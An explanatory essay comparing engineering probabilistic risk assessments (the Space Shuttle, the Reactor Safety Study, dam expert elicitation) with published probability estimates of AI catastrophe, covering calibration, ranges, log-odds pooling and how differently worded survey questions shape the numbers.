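# Do the lessons of engineering overconfidence apply to probability estimates of AI catastrophe?

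## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a complicated system is to fail. They list the accident scenarios, estimate the probability of each and add the probabilities. Some of engineers' failure estimates, formal and informal, have been badly wrong. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches (Fast Company, 2024). In the typical case, a single analysis by one team gave a low probability with a narrow range around it, and the true value lay outside that range.

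People who study artificial intelligence now publish probabilities of a much larger failure. An AI catastrophe is an outcome caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity, causes extinction or permanently removes human control. A person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable is informally called p(doom). Individual estimates range from under 1% to above 90%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the probability at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. Some of the gap may come from wording. The brief calls the event in that study an existential catastrophe in one place and extinction by 2100 in another, and only "existential catastrophe" would include humanity surviving without control of its future.

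The two cases look like opposites, because the engineers had one confident answer while the AI field has hundreds that contradict one another. The field as a whole is clearly not too certain, although each person in it may still be far too sure. What, if anything, should someone who has to act on these numbers learn from the engineering record?

### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn uses a six-sided die to distinguish several things that people tend to lump together as "probability." A player has seen only three of the die's faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

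A natural reply is 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have stars. This is a point estimate, a single number with no range. It rests on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and other assumptions give other numbers. A player who treats each hidden face as a coin flip expects two and a half stars on the whole die and answers 5/12, or about 42%. Someone who takes all the hidden faces for blanks answers 1/6, and someone who takes them all for stars answers 4/6. (Lohn builds an alternative to probability on those two extremes, under the names belief and plausibility.)

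Now suppose a single player replies "somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6". That is a stated range, the interval one analyst gives around their own estimate. If four players instead give the four point estimates above, their answers also run from 1/6 to 4/6, but that difference is the spread between experts. The single player has admitted uncertainty, while each of the four may be fully confident, so the doubt appears only when their answers are compared.

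Experts can be wrong and also understate their uncertainty. Brown and Aspinall (2004), in *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, asked eleven specialists about leaks inside British embankment dams. Each gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. For one question, they considered the time from detecting a leak to losing the dam, and estimated the time that only the slowest tenth of cases would exceed. No value lay inside more than four of the eleven ranges, so at least seven of the ranges were too narrow to include the correct answer, whatever it was.

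### Chance and ignorance

A player who rolls the die faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about which face will land upward. This is chance variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. The player also doesn't know what is on the hidden faces, and this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. Turning over a hidden face reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

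*Geotechnical Systems, Uncertainty, and Risk* (Baecher, 2023) makes the same distinction for soil under dams and storage tanks. An engineer may treat the variation of soil across a site as if it were random, but the soil at any one point has fixed properties that the engineer does not know. The two kinds of uncertainty are often mixed. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. Gusts vary by chance, but engineers learn the pattern of that variation from limited records, so the uncertainty in their model comes partly from lack of knowledge.

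Where the border between the two falls also depends on the model. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the usual odds, and used it in casinos. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, cites the episode to argue that even gambling odds depend on what the person making the prediction chooses to look at. Baecher likewise regards the separation as mostly a modeling convenience.

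Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, since there is no history of repeated events to draw on and the technology interacts with social and political systems that nobody understands well. This seems right, and it helps explain why estimates differ. If a probability mostly reflects what the person estimating it knows and assumes, two careful people can reach very different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

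### What an outcome can test

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the truth turns out as stated. Of 100 events that a forecaster puts at 0.6, about 60 should happen. Höltgen gives a general form: over a set of events, the probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur,

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability given to an event and yᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A player who says 1/3 before each of 600 rolls is predicting 200 stars. If the die has two stars, something close to 200 will come up. If it has four, the count will be nearer 400 and the player will have learned something.

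Ranges for measurable quantities allow a similar test. An analyst who gives 90% ranges for many quantities should find the true value inside about nine out of ten of them. Brown and Aspinall included eleven questions whose answers the organizers had but, they hoped, the dam specialists did not. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, reanalyzed those responses and found that all eleven specialists were overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow. Christian (2004), in *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, writes that engineering experts tend to estimate averages well but understate their uncertainty.

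A forecaster can pass a calibration test without being informative. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster passes the basic test, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Very wide ranges have the same defect. Brown and Aspinall illustrate their scoring method with two questions that both have a true answer of 50. One imaginary expert gives ranges of 10 to 90 and 15 to 80, and another gives 40 to 60 and 45 to 58. All four ranges contain the true answer, and the two experts get the same calibration score. But the expert with the narrow ranges scores about ten times higher on informativeness and gets about ten times the weight in the combined result.

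All of this depends on having something to compare the range with. If the range for the number of stars on the die is "between one and four", anyone who can turn the die over can count the stars and see whether the range contains the answer. If the die is fair, the same count also checks the range of 1/6 to 4/6 for the *probability* of rolling a star. A long series of rolls would work nearly as well.

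Suppose, though, that nobody may look at the hidden faces and that the die falls into the sea after one roll. A star comes up. This is fairly strong evidence against "between 1/100 and 2/100", but it doesn't prove that range wrong in the way that counting five stars would prove "one to four" wrong. Nor does it prove "between 1/6 and 4/6" correct, because the result is a star or a blank, not a number that could fall within either range. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) makes the general point that once people observe an uncertain event, its probability becomes one or zero. Höltgen's equation leads to the same conclusion. With only one event, the left side is p and the right side is 0 or 1, so the two sides can't be equal for any probability in between.

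Wilson and colleagues turn this into a rule about what to ask experts. An expert who can imagine many situations interchangeable with the one at hand can give a range for θ, the proportion of those situations in which the event would occur. The probability of the event on the next occasion is then the average of θ. On the die, equal weight on one, two, three and four stars gives an average of 5/12, so the player with a wide range and the player with a point estimate of 5/12 should place the same bet on a single roll. For many one-off events, no such collection of situations makes sense, even as a thought experiment. Wilson and colleagues then ask for a single probability instead of a range, and it has to cover both chance and ignorance.

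A range around a p(doom) can be meaningful even without repeated trials. Pearl interprets such a range as describing how far an estimate would shift if its owner learned certain facts. Suppose a dishonest gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads six times in ten, and a 10% chance of being loaded equally far toward tails. The probability of heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, but news about the gambler's coin could move that number to 40% or 60%, while hardly any ordinary news would change it for the ordinary coin. Similarly, uncovering the hidden faces could move the player's estimate from 5/12 down to 1/6 or up to 4/6. Someone who gives a range of 5% to 40% for AI catastrophe can mean that their estimate would move within that range if they learned, say, whether a particular safety technique will work. Observers could later check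 whether the estimate had moved about as far as the range implied. That is a weaker test than the one the dam specialists took, and it still does not show whether any of the estimates was right.

The other indirect check is a person's record on different questions. Superforecasters are people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve soon. Höltgen accepts that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust a single new prediction, but thinks it is too much to expect calibration across a handful of grave decisions. His inference from past calibration also holds only if the new question comes from the same population as the old ones. People disagree about whether AI catastrophe belongs in the same population as questions about next year's elections.

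### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing estimates as far apart as 1% and 90%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Someone who estimates 90% therefore gives odds 891 times as high as someone who estimates 1%, although the probability is only 90 times as high.

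Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a probability of 1% becomes about −2.00, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about +0.95. Statisticians usually prefer natural logarithms, which give about −4.60 for 1% and +2.20 for 90%. Equal steps on either scale multiply the odds by equal factors. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but makes the odds about ten times as high, while moving from 50% to 51% raises them by only 4%.

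The choice of scale matters for pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The ordinary average of 1% and 90% is 45.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 23%. The difference comes entirely from the rule, and neither rule is simply the correct one.

### Three answers and where they part

A tolerance limit is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. Many AI sources call it a risk threshold. Dam engineers often plot the yearly probability of an accident against the number of deaths, and some organizations draw a line on the chart above which they consider the risk intolerable. Baecher notes that the US Bureau of Reclamation explicitly declines to use the charts that way. Christian remarks that most people, including engineers, find it hard to settle on an allowable probability of failure.

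One possible lesson from engineering is that anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe should assume the estimate misses unknown or underappreciated risks, and should widen its range to allow for them. These risks are accident scenarios that the assessment leaves out or rates far too low.

Another approach is to measure uncertainty by how much experts disagree. On this view, the experts' estimates together already cover the wide range that the engineering teams' estimates lacked, and a decision-maker should work from that range.

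The third is to stop comparing single probabilities with tolerance limits. Decision-makers would instead require a safety margin, a gap between the calculated risk and the limit that allows for what the calculation misses. Or they would rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model that trigger safeguards however likely people think harm is.

These answers differ on four matters, which the die can illustrate. The first is whether experts share assumptions. If all four players assume the die is fair and somebody has loaded it, the spread of their estimates won't reflect that error. The second is whether the people who give estimates selected themselves, as when only players who suspect hidden stars reply. The third is where the tolerance limit lies. A player who will accept at most a 1-in-10 chance of a star should refuse to roll on any of the four estimates, since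 the lowest is 1/6, but a player who will accept 1/2 can roll on an estimate of 1/3, though not on one of 4/6. The fourth is which AI risk assessments really resemble the engineering ones. Collecting strangers' guesses about a die is very different from a manufacturer inspecting its own die and publishing a single reassuring number.

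## How engineering risk assessments went wrong

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and the whole crew died on two of those flights, or about one in 68. Analysts repeatedly estimated the risk over those years, so the Shuttle offers an unusual chance to compare many estimates for one machine with its actual record.

### The Space Shuttle

In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the main estimates of the probability of losing the crew on a single flight.

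| Year | Who made the estimate, and how | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgment | 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of failure data | about 1/35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, limited in scope | 1/131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis, similar but less integrated | 1/234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope assessments after the Columbia accident | 1/61 to 1/90 |
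| 2011 | Hindsight estimate for the first flight | about 1/12 |

For the hindsight estimate, Teri Hamlin and colleagues took NASA's late risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, and reset it to the Shuttle's design at the time of the first launch. The resulting figure of 1/12 is a model output, not an observed rate. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of the first 24 all returning safely, as they did, would have been only about 12%. So 1/12 may be somewhat too high, but the record doesn't rule it out.

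Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The Wiggins figures imply a 0.25% to 2.5% chance of losing at least one Shuttle by then, while the Weatherwax figure implies a chance of about 52%. A loss by that flight was therefore at least 20 times as likely under the Weatherwax figure as under the Wiggins figures.

On Challenger, hot gas escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. On Columbia, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punctured the wing. People at NASA already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they greatly underestimated both risks. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence after earlier successes, and inadequately tested models.

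To measure the effect, they adjusted the hindsight model by giving booster failure and debris strikes the lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them late in the program. These stood in for what a careful assessor would have believed before the accidents. Just before Challenger's last launch, the full risk was about five times what such an assessor would have calculated, and before the 87th flight it was about three times. NASA had no detailed assessment in 1986, so the factor of five is reconstructed from two versions of a later model and doesn't measure the error of a real forecast.

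### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. The study estimated that a core melt, an accident in which nuclear fuel melts, would happen once per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate just after Chernobyl was ten times the estimate.

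Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been 1/20,000, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more. The study also covered only American plants, whose record is shorter. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, count one core-damage accident (Three Mile Island) in about 3,840 American reactor-years. From that record alone, they calculate a 90% range for the American rate of about 1/100,000 to 1/1,250, which includes the study's figure of 1/20,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%.

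In January 1979, after a critical review, the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable. This was about two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, when there was not yet much of a record to test the estimates against.

### Raju's test and the regulator's reply

Reactor makers later published far lower figures. The French company Areva put the rate of core damage, a slightly wider category than core melts, at about one per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR design. Westinghouse gave about one per 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave one per 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, asked how probable it was that the true rates were this low, given the accidents so far.

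Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year. The probability of n accidents in T reactor-years is then

P(n | λ) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

Raju starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the values of λ a probability density of

p(λ | n) = T (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

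This curve peaks at the observed rate, n/T. The area under it from zero to a manufacturer's figure is the probability that the true rate is no higher than that figure.

Raju counts eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. The probability is about 1 in 10³¹ for the Kudankulam figure and about 5 in 10²⁴ for the EPR's. Raju then assumes that the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, by a factor of up to 50 in all. Even under this assumption, and with the three Fukushima meltdowns counted as one accident, the probability for the EPR's figure is only about 1 in 100 billion. Raju warns against taking any of these numbers as precise.

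The test leaves no real doubt that the makers' figures are far too low for the reactors the world has run, but it is less decisive about new designs. Going from one accident in 1,906 reactor-years to one in 1.4 million would take an improvement of about 740 times, and the model caps the improvement at 50 times. Someone who thinks a new design is hundreds of times safer than the old fleet would reject that cap, and the old fleet's accident record can't settle the disagreement, though their main evidence would be a risk assessment of the kind under dispute.

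The same formula can be applied to the Reactor Safety Study's own figure of 1/20,000. With three accidents, the probability that the true rate is that low or lower is about 0.8%. With six, it is about 0.0015%. The verdict on the study therefore depends heavily on which accidents are included.

Researchers disagree about which accidents to count. Raju includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and another at Greifswald in East Germany. Others leave these out, or add accidents at experimental reactors. Siu and colleagues list published counts ranging from three to eleven events, and worldwide rates ranging from 1/5,000 to 1/1,250.

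Raju counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors as separate accidents, because each contributed its own years of operation to the total, but Benjamin and colleagues count one accident, because one tsunami started it. Raju's choice makes sense for calculating an average rate per reactor. For the probabilities in the test, counting one accident seems better, since the formula assumes independent accidents and these three clearly weren't independent.

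Siu and colleagues reject the whole comparison. They write that probabilistic risk assessments "do not make predictions." They liken an assessment to a model of two fair dice, in which seven is the most likely total but a roll of twelve doesn't make the model wrong. They also object that worldwide accident rates treat all reactors as interchangeable, although risk depends on each plant's design and site, and operators have made many changes since the early accidents. They add that the NRC treats an assessment as one input among several, an approach it calls "risk-informed" decision-making.

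The reply is fair for a single plant or a single accident, but much weaker over thousands of reactor-years. A model that gives double six a probability of 1/36 implies about 100 double sixes in 3,600 rolls. Even if the reactors differ, well-calibrated probabilities for each plant should add up to roughly the number of accidents that occur. A proper test would use the assessments that each plant had at the time, which Raju did not do. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between assessments and the worldwide record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

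### Ranges that are too narrow

"Overconfidence" covers three different errors in cases like these. Analysts give ranges that are too narrow. They leave out accident scenarios, which makes their estimates too low. And when estimates conflict, decision-makers choose the lowest.

The Wiggins range for the Shuttle was too narrow. Its ends differ by a factor of ten, yet every later estimate in the table lies outside it. The British dam specialists made the same kind of error, giving ranges that missed the known answers far too often. A famous experiment of the 1970s shows this error most clearly, because the answer was a height that anyone could measure.

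Hynes and Vanmarcke asked expert engineers to predict how high an embankment could go before it collapsed. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reports that the predictions fell into two clusters and that the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits of both groups. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the engineers gave 95% or 50% ranges, which affects how badly they did. A well-calibrated 50% range misses half the time, so one engineer's miss would mean little, although it would still be worrying if every engineer missed.

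The engineers did better as a group. One cluster of predictions was too low and the other too high, so the range from the lowest prediction to the highest included the true height. The disagreement between the clusters would have been a useful warning, to anyone who noticed it, against confidently trusting either one.

Physicists have made similar mistakes. Strigini cites research showing that corrected values of physical constants repeatedly fell outside the error bounds physicists had stated. One likely cause is that people start from a best guess and adjust it too little. They tend to give narrower ranges when asked for the value that a quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding than when given a value and asked how likely the quantity is to exceed it, although the two questions are equivalent in theory.

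None of this says which way the best guess is wrong. An embankment can turn out stronger than an engineer expects, or weaker.

### Scenarios that are missing

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the probabilities of the scenarios it lists, so every omitted scenario makes the total too low.

Benjamin and colleagues trace two of the three core melts to causes that the Reactor Safety Study did not cover. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that existing analyses did not cover. That leaves Fukushima as the only core melt from a known type of risk, and one such melt in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. On this account, the analysts judged the scenarios they considered fairly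 well but missed others. However, one accident is very little evidence for a rate, and Benjamin and colleagues note that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too.

Omissions can be hard to see even when every component is on the list. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be

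13 × (1/10)¹² × (9/10) ≈ 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Competent analysts do not simply multiply such numbers, and the Reactor Safety Study itself drew attention to single causes that disable several components. But they have to think of the cause, and judge its probability properly, before they can allow for it.

New machines are especially likely to contain faults that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 families of rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of the families had at least five launches, and 28% of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). The failure rate over all launches of all 19 families was about 7%. In the programs that the team studied more closely, the risk of failure halved after about 40 flights, which the team attributed to engineers finding and fixing unexpected faults.

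The Delta rocket shows how much experience with an earlier machine can help. Its predecessor, the Thor, failed in five of ten launches during its first year. Engineers replaced the Thor parts that had proved unreliable, and by Delta's first flight they had found most of the unexpected problems.

Most of these rocket programs had no probabilistic risk assessment, so there was often no forecast to compare with the results. The data can still be used to estimate the rough size of the problem. Applying the long-run failure rate of 7% to a brand-new rocket would have underestimated its risk by a factor of four. Benjamin and colleagues use ratios like this one to suggest safety margins for new systems.

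The Shuttle assessments of the 1990s had gaps that their makers knew about. The 1995 assessment covered only the engines, the boosters and three systems of the orbiter, which carried the crew. The full-scope assessments after Columbia gave higher risks, and changes to the vehicle were probably too small to explain the increase. A new way of applying foam had raised the risk by about 80%, and repairs after Columbia cut it by about 35%, which together would leave it about 17% higher.

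When a risk assessment leaves out scenarios, the analyst needs to raise the estimate as well as widen the range around it. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1/1,000, and the missing scenarios have four times the probability of the listed ones. The true risk is about 1/200. A range from 1/10,000 to 1/100 includes that figure, but it is still centered on 1/1,000 and extends a factor of ten in each direction, even though the missing scenarios can only raise the risk.

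Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and Raju notes that it happened twice in 52,000. Such examples are easy to find, but they don't show how often engineers underestimate risk. Famous failures are a selected sample, because estimates that prove too pessimistic don't lead to public inquiries.

Some engineering risk assessments have been too pessimistic. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA assessment gave the Apollo program a less than 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the assessments. No Apollo astronauts died in space. Early reactor assessments also relied on experts to judge how often events that might start an accident would occur, and Siu and colleagues report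 that these frequencies were too high. Pessimism about the scenarios in an assessment can therefore offset the underestimate caused by leaving others out.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described a disagreement inside NASA about the probability of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1/100, while managers gave the official figure of 1/100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

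Feynman collected four estimates of the failure probability for the main engines alone. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1/10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1/300, and the managers they reported to said 1/100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman also roughly estimated the risk from kinds of engine failure not yet seen. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three times in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission used an engine for about 500 seconds, so that period equaled 500 missions, and the risk from new kinds of failure alone was about 1/500 per engine per mission. Known but unsolved problems would add to that risk.

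NASA had to study the risk of booster failure because the Shuttle was due to launch the Galileo spacecraft, which carried plutonium. According to Jones, the study found that boosters of this kind had failed in about one launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1/1,000, or even 1/10,000, the two ends of the Wiggins range. Air Force reviewers complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction."

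NASA officials argued that the failure record came from uncrewed rockets and that engineers take more care when people are on board. Feynman accepted part of this. He started from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The officials also argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

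The managers' estimate of 1/100,000 was ten times lower than the most optimistic end of the Wiggins range, so they did not simply choose it from the formal assessments in the table. They had higher estimates available and did not act on them.

The nuclear industry and its regulator, the NRC, have also disagreed about risk for decades. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, compared their calculations for the same incidents. For the ten most serious incidents of 1969 to 1979, the industry's estimate of the risk of a meltdown averaged about 12% of the NRC's. That average includes Three Mile Island, where both put the risk at 100% because the core had melted. For the other nine, the industry's estimate was always below 7% of the NRC's. For ten serious safety violations after 2000, it averaged about 13% of the NRC's.

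These comparisons probably exaggerate the usual gap, because Lochbaum used incidents that the NRC had rated as serious, which favors cases where the NRC's estimate was high. We also can't tell from them which estimates were right, and builders' incentives to report low risks are only one possible explanation for the gap. But they show that two groups of specialists can study the same plant with the same general method and disagree by a factor of ten.

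The usual contrast between united engineers and a divided AI field fits the Reactor Safety Study, where one project produced one headline figure, but not the Shuttle, where engineers estimated the risk at 1/100 and managers at 1/100,000. In odds, those two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,010, which is more than the factor of 891 between estimates of 1% and 90% for AI catastrophe.

The more important difference is that estimates of AI catastrophe conflict in public, while NASA presented an official figure and most outsiders learned about the engineers' view only after seven people had died. In 1985, someone with access to all the numbers could have stated a range from 1/35 to 1/100,000, which would have included the Shuttle's eventual record of one loss in about 68 flights, although not the hindsight estimate of 1/12 for the first flight. But managers who had already dismissed their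 own engineers' estimate would probably have dismissed the high end of that range too.

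## What published estimates of AI catastrophe say, and whether they measure the same thing

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe often refer to different events. Some are for the death of every human, some for the death of a tenth of humanity, and others for people permanently losing control of their future. Some cover the next three years and others have no end date. Part of the spread between experts' estimates therefore comes from these differences rather than from disagreement about AI. The NASA engineers and managers who disagreed about the Shuttle were estimating the same event, the loss of one vehicle on one flight.

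### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly make predictions about AI. In this round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years.

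The experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and the median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the median estimates for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%.

People who work on existential risk give higher numbers. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover other causes too, and one respondent's main worry was nuclear war following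 a collapse of civilization. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans, as long as human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Several AI researchers have published estimates since September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, according to McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that this assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

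Two people can also give the same number and mean different things by it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and gives no date. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also gives about 50%, but for humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 if nobody substantially slows AI development. Faisal (2026) quotes Jurkovic's full statement in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

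Many other well-known estimates lack a clearly defined event. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists p(doom) values of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or loss of control. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, also gave no number, and spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

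### Older surveys, and a table

The two most-cited surveys are older. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from several threats to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered one question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

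Researchers have since mostly asked different questions, surveyed different groups, or both. *Prioritizing risks from AI* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. Its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization.

| Date | Who answered | Number | Event | By when | Estimate |
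|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Not given in the summary | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period | 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
| February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| By July 2026 | International AI experts | 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilization-scale intangible harm | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
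| November 2026 | Jurkovic | 1 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | About 50%, without a substantial slowdown |
| October 2026 | Turner | 1 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three |
| October 2026 | Irving | 1 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Williams | 1 | Extinction | Three years | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
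| September 2026 | Hubinger | 1 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| October 2023 | Published AI researchers | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 88 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | 29 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |

Some recent surveys don't belong in the table, because they contain no probabilities. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could hold that view with a p(doom) of 1% or of 60%. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed placed the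 risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing AI leadership, which could reflect either a high estimate of the risk or a low tolerance for it.

### How much the event, the date and the condition matter

Comparing one group's answers to different questions is the cleanest way to measure how much the question affects the estimate. The table below makes such comparisons using medians from LEAP and the 2022 tournament, except in the last row, which compares different groups' answers to the same question.

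| What changes | Who answered | Median | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: from over 10% of humanity dying to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | LEAP experts | From 1% (slow) or 5% (rapid) to 62% | About 160 or 31 |
| Date: from 2030 to 2100, rapid progress | LEAP experts | 1% to 10% | 11 |
| Date: from 2030 to 2100, slow progress | LEAP experts | 0.08% to 2% | 25 |
| Date: from 2030 to 2100, extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% to 3% | About 155 |
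| Date: from 2030 to 2100, extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% to 0.38% | About 3,800 |
| Condition: from slow to rapid progress, by 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% to 10% | 5 |
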